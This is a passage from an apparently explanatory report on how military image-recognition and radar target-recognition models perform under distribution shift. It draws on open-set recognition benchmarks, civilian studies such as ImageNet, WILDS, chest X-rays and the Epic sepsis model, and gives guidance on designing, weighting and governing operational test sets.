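*Electromagnetic Scattering Kernel Guided Reciprocal Point Learning for SAR Open-Set Recognition* (2024) compared methods on MSTAR with the same three unknown vehicles and found that more accurate classifiers were also better at rejecting unknowns. Awais and colleagues found no such link when they changed the unknown class. With cargo ships held out as the unknown, the best FUSARShip classifier was 97% accurate on the remaining classes, yet no detector exceeded 63%. Both findings can hold, because better features help against a given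 unknown, but some unknowns are much closer to the known classes than others.

Test results for aircraft look better. *JointHRRP-Net* (2026) used radar range profiles, which show how strongly each part of an aircraft reflects along the radar's line of sight. Its AUROC was 90.5% with nine known and three unknown aircraft types under simulated combinations of jamming. It accepted 99.75% of the known aircraft, but this figure means little alone because a detector that accepts everything would score 100%.

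AUROC also doesn't measure whether the model names the known objects correctly. *SmoothOperator* (2026) uses the open-set classification rate, which does. For each threshold, this measure compares the share of known objects that the model accepts and names correctly with the share of unknown objects it accepts. If a model accepts every T-72 but labels it a T-62, those images don't count toward the first share.

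### Models that match images with words

Vision-language models such as CLIP learn from images paired with text. They place images and phrases in a common feature space, so a user can add a class by typing its name. *What Remains OOD?* (2026) describes several detectors built on such models. One of them, MCM, applies softmax to the similarities between the image and the known names. NegLabel adds a list of other names and scores how far the image matches the known ones instead:

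familiarity = A / (A + B),

where A is the sum of exp(similarity/τ) over the known names, B is the same sum over the other names, and τ is here a temperature.

If the known names are military vehicles and the other list includes "tree" and "harvester", this method should work well on trees and harvesters. A launcher that entered service last month is harder, because the closest phrase on either list may be "missile launcher", which is a known class.

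*A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Noda, Miyai and colleagues, 2025) introduced three harder benchmarks because scores on the usual ones were too close to the maximum to compare recent methods. Detectors based on CLIP had difficulty with all three, to varying degrees, and none was consistently the best. On satellite and aerial images, *OpenEarthSensing* (2025) found that maximum softmax probability and the largest logit did relatively well among methods that use only the image and need no retraining. Buyers should therefore ask for these simple scores for comparison.

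Radar images are a harder case because they look nothing like the photographs CLIP learned from. In Shaya's early tests on MSTAR, classifiers using fixed features from CLIP, or from a radar version called SARCLIP, did much worse than networks trained fully on the task.

Large models can also fail on unusual-looking examples of familiar classes. *OODBench* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, was 86.7% accurate on ordinary images and 58.9% on the hardest set, where guessing would give 50%. Newer models may well do better.

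Held-out classes are of little use for testing models trained on images from the internet. A developer can leave the T-72 out of a small network's training data, but images collected from the internet probably include thousands of T-72s. Most companies do not publish their training data, so outsiders cannot tell which vehicles are absent from it.

### Unknowns that somebody chose

Every unknown object in a test is one that a tester thought of and could obtain. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025), for example, tests a radar network with greyscale photographs of household objects and random noise. Failure on these inputs would be alarming, but neither kind will appear in a radar image of a battlefield.

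Held-out MSTAR vehicles are more realistic, but images of one vehicle type often share a patch of ground, so leaving out the vehicle also leaves out its ground. A detector could then score well by flagging the unfamiliar grass instead of the unfamiliar vehicle. Inkawhich's results suggest that the background matters. With outlier exposure, the AUROC for simulated vehicles was ten points higher on roads than on grass, and the known vehicles had all stood on grass.

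The number of unfamiliar types in a test also limits what it can show, however many images there are of each. If a detector reliably flags all three types that the testers held out, the share of all unfamiliar types it can flag could still be as low as 37% at 95% confidence, because 0.37³ is about 5%. This bound also assumes that the three types are a random sample of those the force will meet, which they can't be if the enemy has yet to build some of them.

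Rotating the held-out classes helps, as does reporting the worst result beside the average. Another remedy is to have people other than the system's developers invent the unknowns. In DARPA's SAIL-ON programme, which began in 2019, some teams created novelties for games and for perception tasks such as image recognition, while others built systems without knowing what would change. A trial started under normal conditions and then introduced a change at an unannounced point. Evaluators measured how often a system detected the change without an earlier false alarm, how long detection took, and how well the system performed afterwards.

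Delay and recovery are worth measuring because a force needs to know how many launchers a model will misidentify before anyone notices. But success at a game with altered rules is weak evidence of how a model will perform on radar images, and the programme tested only novelties that its teams could imagine.

### What rejection costs

Rejected images usually go to an analyst. Suppose a detector rejects 5% of known vehicles and 40% of unknown ones, which is roughly what an AUROC of 84% implies. The table shows what happens to 1,000 images when unknown vehicles are rare and when they make up half of the images.

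| | 20 unknown vehicles | 500 unknown vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Images sent to an analyst | 57 | 225 |
| Images the model names | 943 | 775 |
| Named images that show an unknown | 12 (1.3%) | 300 (39%) |

Analysts' work grows fourfold, yet the unflagged answers become far less reliable. A stricter threshold could flag 80% of the unknown vehicles, but it would also flag about 29% of the known ones. With 500 unknowns among 1,000 images, analysts would receive 543 images, and 22% of the remaining answers would still be wrong because the vehicle was unknown.

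Other kinds of shift make this worse. When Inkawhich tested known vehicles at a depression angle of 30 degrees instead of 15, their scores overlapped heavily with those of unknown vehicles. A threshold strict enough to reject the unknowns would also have rejected most of the known vehicles at the new angle. Thresholds also become less accurate as more new kinds of target appear, according to *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery* (2024).

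When a drone has no radio link, no analyst can check its choice of target. On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which summarises New York Times reporting, reports that operators sent the drone towards the station and its software chose the final target. Researchers said code on an unencrypted computer module showed which categories of object the system had been trained to attack. The published accounts name propane tanks but do not give the full list.

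DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that the drone failed to get around an apartment building, hit a wall before reaching any tank, and exploded near people sheltering there. The deaths are therefore not evidence that the model mistook an unfamiliar object for a propane tank. Better rejection of unknown objects would probably not have prevented them, because the drone may have identified its target correctly and still flown into the wall.

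## What civilian machine learning shows about distribution shift

Much of the military evidence on distribution shift comes from data on parked vehicles, a few trials and figures that officials gave to journalists. Civilian researchers can publish their images, test thousands of models on them and check later which hospital patients were ill. Their work helps answer questions that the military evidence leaves open, such as whether the model that performs best on familiar data also performs best on unfamiliar data.

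### A test set made twice

ImageNet is a collection of internet photographs of animals and everyday objects that researchers used for years to compare image classifiers. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made a second test set by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs uploaded to the same website in a similar period and hired workers on the same online marketplace to check them under the original instructions.

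Every model did worse on the new photographs, and the best fell from 83% to 72%. With 10,000 new images, chance explains only about one point of that. Another suspect was the decade that developers had spent tuning models on the old test images. Tuning should have hurt the newest models most, but they lost slightly less than older ones. The scores closely followed a line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 percentage points.

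A model with 80% on the old set would therefore score about 69% on the new one. The ranking of the models hardly changed.

Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder to classify. When they kept only the easiest candidate photographs, the scores almost returned to their old level. Models have improved greatly since 2019, but the result still matters to buyers. If two companies report 83% and 72%, each on its own test set, the whole difference could come from small decisions about which photographs to keep.

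### Satellite images split by year and region

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) is a collection of ten datasets with distribution shifts that occur in practice. One contains satellite photographs for a model to sort into 62 categories of building and land use. The researchers trained a network on images from 2002 to 2013, then tested it on images of other locations, from the same years and from 2016 to 2018. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

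| Region | Test images from 2002–2013 | Test images from 2016–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 69.1 | 32.3 |
| Americas | 61.4 | 55.7 |
| Asia | 58.9 | 55.4 |
| Europe | 58.4 | 55.6 |
| Oceania | 69.9 | 59.1 |
| All images | 59.7 | 53.0 |

The overall loss is about seven points, but the loss in Africa is 37 points. A tester who compared regions on the older images would have rated Africa among the safest places to use the model, and one who compared years on the overall average would have seen only a modest decline. The large drop in Africa appears only when the results are split by both region and year.

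To check whether the later images were simply harder, the researchers replaced half of the training images with later images of the same kind, keeping the total constant. Accuracy in Africa, the worst region, rose from 32.3% to 48.6% on the same test images, so unfamiliarity explains at least 16 points of the loss there. Koh and colleagues suspect that label shift also contributed, because the African images show many more single homes and fewer recreational facilities. A shortage of training images cannot by itself explain the loss, since Oceania also had few.

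*OT on the Map* (2026) divides the same dataset by country, because conditions vary so much within a continent that even "Africa" is a coarse category.

The benchmark is poor evidence of how often shifts do harm, because Koh and colleagues included only datasets with a large drop in performance. They left out a dataset on recognising objects from cars in different locations because the drop was too small. They also rejected New York police records of weapon searches. Predictions were much worse for some groups and places, but training specifically on those cases did not help, which suggests that the cause was noisy data rather than a shift.

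Training methods designed to cope with shifts did little to close the gap. On the satellite images, three such methods all did slightly worse than ordinary training. An earlier comparison called DomainBed tested 14 methods on seven image datasets. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), it showed that most of the gains reported until then came from inconsistent evaluation.

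### Does the best model at home stay the best?

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and compared their accuracy on familiar and shifted data. On many datasets the points fell almost exactly on a line, once the researchers had stretched the scale near 0% and 100%:

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy) + b,

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the bell curve's cumulative distribution. With a = 1 and b = −0.5, for example, a model with 90% on familiar data would score 78% on shifted data, and one with 95% would score 87%. For the satellite images, the line explained 98.4% of the variation among 162 models.

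A buyer could therefore choose the model with the best score on familiar data. But predicting how well that model will do in the new setting requires a and b, and finding those requires testing several models on labelled images from that setting.

The pattern also has serious exceptions. Miller and colleagues found one in slides of breast cancer tissue. Networks with 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals scored from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at a new hospital. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) studied the same slides in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, varying how long they trained the last layer of each network. Longer training often raised accuracy slightly at the familiar hospitals and lowered it at the new one. They found similar reversals, to varying degrees, in four of five other datasets. Earlier comparisons had missed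 the effect because they compared networks only after a fixed amount of training.

A correlation across all the shifted data can also hide subsets in which the relationship reverses. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,800 models on chest X-rays from a hospital system that none had trained on. Across all 71,433 images, the correlation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on the new X-rays was 0.86. On a subset of 55,000 images it was −0.60, so models that were more accurate on familiar data tended to be less accurate on that subset.

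The result is less alarming than it sounds, because an algorithm had searched for images with this property. However, the researchers confirmed it on models that the search had not used, and random subsets kept the positive correlation. The subset also made medical sense, as it contained more patients with certain conditions of the lining around the lungs. In photographs from wildlife cameras, a similar search picked out partly hidden animals and infrared pictures, while the excluded images included bobcats in the centre of the frame in daylight. A military buyer will care most about similar cases, in which the target is partly hidden.

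The linear relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy may have looked so general because of the benchmarks used. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that most popular benchmarks lack the kind of shift that makes shortcuts harmful. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that label errors combined with irrelevant features can be enough to reverse the relationship. Combat imagery often has both label errors and irrelevant features.

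### Equal scores, different models

Two networks can perform differently in the field even if they have the same design, training data and test score. Developers start training from random parameter values, and different starting values lead to different networks. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 networks on ImageNet that differed only in their starting values. On ordinary test images the networks scored nearly the same, averaging 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions they averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and the ordinary scores did not reliably predict which networks would do better.

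The researchers call this underspecification, because the training data and test score do not determine which of many possible networks the training will produce. They also found it in medical imaging, where ten versions of a network for detecting eye disease varied more on images from a new type of camera than on the standard test. Two versions had almost the same calibration on the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one. Only 287 images came from the new camera type, but the extra variation was larger than chance would easily explain.

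A test result applies only to the trained network that was tested, not to others trained by the same method. When Maven's vendors retrained their models overnight, each new version needed its own test in snow, even if its score on the usual images had not changed.

### Chest X-rays from three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, or both. They tested each network at both institutions and at a third hospital system in Indiana. The study simulated screening and was not a trial on patients under treatment. The table gives each network's AUROC, which measures how well it separated patients with pneumonia from those without.

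| Training images | NIH | Mount Sinai | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

The Mount Sinai network lost 0.085 when it moved to NIH, and the NIH network lost 0.055 when it moved the other way. These losses reflect both the networks' unfamiliarity with the new images and differences in how difficult each hospital's images are. Comparing both networks on the same images separates the two effects. On NIH images, the Mount Sinai network was only 0.033 behind the NIH network, while on Mount Sinai images, the NIH network was 0.107 behind the Mount Sinai network. The NIH network therefore transferred worse, even though it lost less when it moved. Different software had produced the labels at the two institutions, which may account for part of its shortfall.

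The network trained on both sources did no worse in Indiana, where it scored 0.815, than on the two institutions that supplied its training data, where it scored 0.733 and 0.805 separately. The study's best-known comparison is easy to misread because it sets the Indiana score against 0.931 on a pooled test set from those two institutions. The pooled score was inflated because 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% at NIH. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave 0.861 on the pooled set, and another network could identify the hospital from an X-ray more than 99.9% of the time.

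Zech and colleagues then built training sets that varied only the difference in pneumonia rates between the institutions. A tenfold difference raised the pooled score, but the gain did not carry over to Indiana. A military test set would have the same flaw if most of its tanks came from one range and most of its empty fields from another.

A model can perform worse on a second dataset even when both datasets come from the same hospital. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a network for detecting COVID-19 on two sets of X-rays from one institution, collected over overlapping periods. Its AUROC was 0.76 on the original set and 0.67 on the other.

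### A sepsis model in use

The Epic Sepsis Model is a better parallel to a fielded military system, because hundreds of American hospitals used it on real patients. It warns staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems developed it on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published a test of the model on about 38,000 hospital stays there. Its AUROC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had stated, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*.

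MedCity News (2021) presented the model's AUROC of 0.63 as the share of patients it classified correctly, but AUROC is not accuracy. According to Patient Safety Solutions, the model detected 33% of sepsis cases and correctly raised no alert for 83% of patients without sepsis. Since sepsis occurred in 7% of stays, the model's precision was only about 13%.

Some of the gap between the two AUROC figures comes from the labels. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise. Results also depended on the site, and *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside evaluations of the model have produced AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83.

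Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022 that each hospital can tune on its own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, all of which had tuned it. The table shows the alert threshold each health system would need to detect 60% of sepsis cases.

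| Health system | Share of patients with sepsis | AUROC | Threshold | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version outperformed the old one at every site, so the combination of local data and a better design helped, though the study's results don't show how much each contributed. Performance still varied widely between sites. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC but lower precision than Oregon, because sepsis was rarer at MetroHealth. Using MetroHealth's threshold of 35 in Michigan would have missed more than 40% of the cases there.

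### Large pretrained models

Pretraining a network on a large, varied set of images can help considerably under distribution shift. D'Amour and colleagues also tested a larger network pretrained on about 300 million images. It scored 86% on the standard test, compared with 76% for their ordinary networks, and 52% compared with 26% on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in unusual positions and settings. But pretraining did not remove underspecification. Thirty versions of the large network scored almost the same on ordinary images, but their scores on images with altered contrast had a standard deviation of 1.9 points.

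For satellite images, Miller and colleagues found that networks pretrained on ImageNet fell on the same line as the others. Pretraining could raise a network's scores on both familiar and shifted data, but the shifted score was no higher than the familiar score would predict. On wildlife photographs, pretrained networks followed a different line. These networks are small by current standards, so the satellite result does not show how a model trained on billions of images would perform.

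It is also hard to tell whether such a model can handle a new setting or was already trained on data from it. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that the standard definition requires an unseen test setting but does not address the data used for pretraining. Researchers commonly train a network on photographs, paintings and cartoons, then test it on sketches. If the network was pretrained on sketches from the internet, the test does not measure how well it handles an unseen setting.

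For some purposes this doesn't matter. A model that has seen thousands of photographs of T-72s in snow may really be better at finding T-72s in snow. The gain is much less likely to extend to a launcher that nobody has photographed, or to a sensor whose images are not online. The 2026 radar results fit this explanation. Shaya found that fixed features from the vision-language model CLIP did poorly on MSTAR, and the radar foundation model SARATR-X still failed on most vehicles in new scenes. Armed forces' classified images are unlikely to have been in a commercial model's training data, so they make a cleaner test than anything on the internet.

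### What theory can guarantee

A well-known result by Shai Ben-David and colleagues, published in 2010, limits how badly a classifier can do in a new setting. For a model h that chooses between two classes,

ε_new(h) ≤ ε_old(h) + ½d + λ.

Here ε is the error rate, and d is the distance between the inputs in the two settings, measured by how well models of this type can tell them apart. The term λ is the lowest sum of error rates in the old and new settings that a single model of this type could achieve.

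Testers can measure the old error with their existing labels and estimate d from unlabelled images of the new place, but they can't estimate λ without labels from the new place. For example, if the decoy drones in Ukraine have the same radar echoes as armed drones, the inputs have not changed and d is zero. A model that always answers "armed" made no errors before the decoys appeared, so anyone who assumed that λ was zero would predict no errors now. If half the drones are decoys, λ and the new error rate are both 50%, but finding that out requires inspecting the drones.

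Even when λ is small, such bounds are often too loose to be useful. If the old error is 5%, half the distance is 40 points and λ is 2%, the new error is guaranteed only to be at most 47%, which is barely better than guessing. Miller and colleagues note that such bounds allow a wide range of outcomes, whereas real models often fall close to a line when their accuracy on new data is plotted against their accuracy on old data.

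Researchers have tried to use that regularity without new labels. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) found that when accuracy follows a line, the rate at which pairs of networks agree tends to follow a similar one. Agreement can be measured on unlabelled images and used to estimate accuracy. The method would fail on the decoys, because all the networks would agree on the same wrong answer. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that current methods for predicting accuracy fail on datasets with strong shortcuts, though they work reasonably well within a single class, where the shortcut is absent.

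Training a network to represent old and new inputs similarly does not solve the problem either. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) explains that the network may match backgrounds instead of objects. In its tests on data with shortcuts, most existing methods helped little, and some did worse than ordinary training.

### How much carries over to defence

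The civilian finding that performance drops in new settings carries over well to military systems. A network trained on military images can also rely on details that happen to be useful in its training data, and Maven's trouble in the Philippines and Ukraine fits the civilian pattern. There is strong reason to expect a drop, but it is not certain. Zech and colleagues found no significant difference between familiar and new hospitals in two of five comparisons, and Koh and colleagues had to discard several shifts that did little harm to performance. A force can reasonably assume a drop until a test in the new setting shows otherwise.

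Average scores can also mislead in military tests, because the problem is arithmetic and does not depend on the subject. An average can hide poor results on satellite images of Africa or differences in pneumonia rates between hospitals, and it can hide failures to detect launchers under nets when most of the test images show parked trucks. Splitting a test by site works for any subject too. Holding out a whole hospital or test range removes all of that site's clues at once, so testers do not have to guess whether a model relies on hospital equipment, grass or camera settings. But this only tests for differences between the sites they have, so three similar ranges in one desert would reveal little about how a model performs in a forest.

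Performance drops in civilian studies do not predict how large the drops will be in military use. Researchers chose many of the civilian datasets because the drops were large, so a force that keeps the same sensor over the same border might see a smaller one. The drop could also be larger, because an enemy has every reason to make the model perform worse, whereas hospitals do not face patients who study the model and disguise their symptoms.

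Civilian users can also learn from their mistakes in a way armed forces often cannot. The Michigan researchers had more than 2,600 confirmed sepsis cases, 7% of about 38,000 hospital stays, including cases the model had missed. Even so, their results came out three years after Epic released the model. An armed force may confirm only a few dozen launchers in a campaign and never learn how many it missed. The second sepsis model and the improved satellite network both depended on data from the new setting, so their scores are a poor guide to how a military model will perform in its first weeks in a new theatre.

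## Designing a test set that represents the operation

A force that wants to predict how a model will perform in its first weeks in a new theatre has to choose its test data deliberately, rather than use whatever images it already has. The first step is to write down what the model is for. For example, the statement might say that a drone with one type of thermal camera will search for armoured vehicles along a northern border between November and March, and that an analyst will check every alarm before anyone acts on it.

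Each part of the statement affects how the test is designed. The sensor and season are fixed, so the testers can leave out summer images. The analyst can discard some false alarms, so a missed vehicle matters more than a false alarm. If the force later removes the analyst, it will need a new test with many more images of empty ground. In practice, such statements are often poor. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that requirements for autonomous systems are often too broad, too narrow or untestable.

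### Factors and ranges

The testers then list what could change the result and choose levels for each factor. In the border example, they might choose these:

| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Terrain | open field, forest edge, road, village |
| Weather | clear, overcast, fog, falling snow |
| Depression angle | 20°, 40°, 60°, 80° |
| State of the vehicle | bare, netted, dug in, wrecked |
| Clutter nearby | none, civilian cars, farm machinery, decoys |

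The ranges come from weather records, flight logs and intelligence reports. The list includes wrecks because the system should not raise an alarm for them. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 Part 1* (2024), which sets rules for military AI, also calls for edge cases inside, on and beyond the boundary of the intended conditions. Here, those could include a few flights in late October or at a depression angle of 15 degrees.

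No list of conditions will be complete. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, defines a complete data set as one for which somebody has identified every sample that can affect safety. But it also says that fielded models will certainly meet conditions missing from their training data. Testers should therefore update the list whenever drone crews report a condition that isn't on it.

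### How many trials

By the same calculation as for false alarms, testers need about 300 independent trials without an error to support the claim, at 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 1%. If the model makes one error, they need 473 trials to support the same claim, and with two errors they need 628.

When the 300 trials are a random sample of conditions on the border, the 1% limit applies to the average over those conditions. The limit is much weaker for any single condition. If 15 of the trials (5%) took place in fog and none produced an error, they show only that the error rate in fog is below 18%.

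Proving the 1% limit separately for every combination is practically impossible. Five factors with four levels each make 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations, and running 300 trials for each would take about 307,000 trials. A crew that staged and filmed 50 trials a day would need almost 17 years.

Few buyers need such proof, since many of the models tested so far miss at least a fifth of their targets. Buyers would learn more from knowing whether a model finds 80% of netted vehicles or 50%. Testing each of the 1,024 combinations once would give 256 trials at each level of each factor and 64 for each pair of levels, such as netted vehicles in fog. At a detection rate of 80%, the standard error would be 2.5 percentage points for a single level and 5 for a pair. But the crew would still have to stage 1,024 different scenes.

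### Covering every pair

A much smaller set of scenes can include every pair of levels at least once. With three factors at two levels each, there are eight possible scenes, but these four are enough:

| Scene | Ground | View | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | snow | overhead | netted |
| 2 | snow | oblique | bare |
| 3 | no snow | overhead | bare |
| 4 | no snow | oblique | netted |

For five factors with four levels each, 16 scenes are enough to cover every pair of levels from different factors. There are ten ways to choose two factors and 16 pairs of levels for each choice, or 160 pairs in all. Each scene contains ten pairs, so 16 well-chosen scenes cover each pair exactly once. With 300 trials per scene, the total falls from about 307,000 trials for every combination to 4,800, which take 96 days to film.

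The 16 scenes leave most combinations of three or more levels untested. They include only 160 of the 640 possible trios, so they have a 75% chance of missing a failure that occurs only when snow, an overhead view and shade coincide. Covering every trio takes at least 64 scenes.

The cause of a failure can also be hard to find. If a model fails only in scene 1 of the small example, the cause could be snow with an overhead view, snow with nets, nets with an overhead view, or all three together. To find out, the testers have to stage three of the missing scenes, each keeping one of those pairs and changing the third factor.

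Pairwise testing came from software engineering, where a faulty combination of settings usually fails every time, so one trial exposes it. A recognition model, however, may detect a tank under camouflage netting in fog one day and miss it the next. Each combination of conditions therefore needs repeated trials, preferably with different vehicles and places.

### Comparing the test with the field

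The same counting can show how well existing data covers an operation. Let F be the set of pairs in records from the field and T the set of pairs in the test data. The share of field pairs that the test covers is

coverage = |F ∩ T| / |F|.

Suppose flight records from the border contain 120 of the 160 pairs and the test data contains 90 of those 120. Coverage is 75%, and the testers can film the 30 missing pairs next. If the training data contains only 70 of the 90, the testers can score the other 20 separately to measure the model's performance on combinations it has not trained on.

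Coverage is a check for gaps and cannot predict a score. A pair counts as covered even if the test has only one image of it, and a rare pair counts as much as a common one. The calculation also leaves out unrecorded factors, such as a change in the camera's software.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational testing of AI, suggests two kinds of measure, one comparing the test data with the training data and the other comparing it with the operational environment. The second is essential because the first can mislead by itself. In the border example, pictures of a desert would differ greatly from the training data without representing the border any better.

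### Independent samples

Three hundred images are not 300 independent trials if they show the same few vehicles. For n images with m of each vehicle, the effective number of trials is roughly

n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ],

where ρ is the correlation between results on two images of the same vehicle. If the testers film ten vehicles 30 times each and ρ is 0.5, their 300 images are worth about 19 independent trials. A perfect score would then support only an error rate below about 14%, not 1%. Filming 20 vehicles 15 times each would double the effective number to about 38 without adding an image.

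The testers also have to withhold the test images from the developers. Suppose 20 versions of a model all have a true detection rate of 80%, and their errors are independent. On a test set of 400 images, each score has a standard error of two points, so the best of the 20 will score about 84% on average by luck. Developers who see every score and submit the version with the highest will therefore overstate its performance. Recht and colleagues found little harm from a decade of such tuning on ImageNet, but ImageNet's test set was far larger than most military ones. One solution is to withhold a second set and use it only once, on the chosen version.

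### Reporting and reweighting

A useful test report gives the score and number of trials for each condition, along with an average weighted by how often each condition occurs in the field. It should also include scores on the background alone and, where the images span several months, scores in time order. With 20 conditions, about one of the 95% confidence intervals will miss the true value by chance, so testers should check a surprisingly bad result on new images before anyone redesigns the model.

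To calculate the weighted average, testers give each test image the weight

w(x) = p_field(x) / p_test(x),

which is how common that kind of image is in the field divided by how common it is in the test. This is called importance weighting. Multiplying p_test(x) by w(x) gives p_field(x), so the weighted test has the same mix as the field. The table shows an invented test with 1,000 images of intact vehicles.

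| Vehicle | Share of test | Share of field | Weight | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | 60% | 30% | 0.5 | 90% |
| Netted | 30% | 40% | 1.33 | 70% |
| Dug in | 10% | 30% | 3 | 50% |

The unweighted detection rate is 80%, and the weighted rate is 70%. Weighting makes the estimate less precise, because the 100 images of dug-in vehicles now determine 30% of the result. The effective sample size is (Σw)²/Σw², or about 630 images instead of 1,000.

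Weighting test results to match the field fails if the test has no examples of something that occurs there. Suppose a fifth of the vehicles in the field are parked in open-sided barns, which the test left out. Their weight is their share in the field divided by their share in the test, or 0.2 divided by zero. A program that calculates weights only for the images it has will return the 70% detection rate for the other vehicles without reporting an error. The true rate could be anywhere from 56%, if the model misses every vehicle in a barn, to 76%, if it finds them all. The testers should publish that range.

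A couple of examples hardly help. If two of the 1,000 images showed barns, each would have a weight of 100, and a single lucky detection would raise the overall score by ten points.

Like the correction for prevalence, weighting assumes that each condition looks the same in the test as in the field, so it cannot allow for a new kind of net that blocks heat.

### What official rules require

American and British rules both separate the data that developers use from the data for an independent check, but they use confusingly different names.

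| Purpose | American manual | British JSP 936 |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting the model | Training data | Training data |
| Checking progress and tuning | Validation data | Test data |
| Shared check of the finished model | Test data | – |
| Independent check | Independent test data | Verification data |

The Department of Defense manual requires the independent test set to be operationally representative, share no instances with the other sets, and stay hidden from developers. The set must also include examples unlike the training data and should grow over time. Testers have to define what counts as an adequate test and detect when field data drifts.

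These are good rules with two weaknesses. Two frames filmed a second apart are arguably different instances, so a programme could follow the wording while testing on the same tank in the same field it trained on. The rules also allow the independent set to be entirely synthetic. The error rate Camus and colleagues estimated from simulated test images was about half the real one, so a purely synthetic set could make a model look much better than it is.

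JSP 936 calls for verification data collected separately from the training data "where possible". If a programme has to divide a single data set, the British rules require a check that the parts have the same characteristics as the whole, so any flaw in the collection will be in every part. The requirements for a British system must also state the data distributions for training and testing. A tester needs these distributions to calculate weights, particularly because JSP 936 suggests over-representing rare classes.

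The Department of War's list of manuals, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, still included the American manual in July 2026, with no changes since December 2024. JSP 936 remains Britain's main framework for military AI, according to *AI in defence* by the law firm Hogan Lovells.

Other American documents are less binding. The 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems is expressly not a directive, and it excludes decision aids that do not physically act, so it would not cover a map of detections such as Maven Smart System. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* lists a separate guidebook for AI-enabled systems from February 2025.

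In 2023 the National Academies advised the Air Force to adopt the testing frameworks of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office until formal rules appeared, and the manual has since supplied them. In a January 2026 memo, the Department of War told the office to align all AI policy guidance with the department's new strategy, and it is unclear how much of the frameworks survived. The memo also allows waivers of requirements not set by law, and these may extend to the manual's rule on withheld data.

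Enforcing the rules also takes staff. The manual makes the operational test agencies and the organisations that run live-fire tests responsible for the withheld data, but the Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees their work. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by GAO, which audits the government for Congress, reports that the office's civilian positions fell from 89 in May 2025 to 30 in June, then rose to 45 by January 2026. The Pentagon said it was cutting redundant functions that the law did not require, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

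GAO found that a stoppage on a support contract disrupted the office's access to test data for about two months because a contractor runs the repository. GAO asked whether the Pentagon needs its own repository. Fewer specialists are now available to ask how an AI model's test set was made, although the cuts do not show that any particular model was inadequately tested.

### Field first or test first

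Defense Secretary Hegseth wants to field systems sooner and improve them while they are in use. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said in November 2025, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The Department of War memo calls for feedback within days so that updates arrive faster than the enemy can adapt.

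The best argument for this approach is that a representative test set may not exist until the fighting starts. The Americans could not have tested Maven on the 2022 Russian invasion in advance, and they improved it with images from the war. An enemy that keeps changing its camouflage can also make a careful test obsolete before the testers finish it. Meanwhile, units waiting for the model have to find the enemy without it, and some soldiers may die because they fail.

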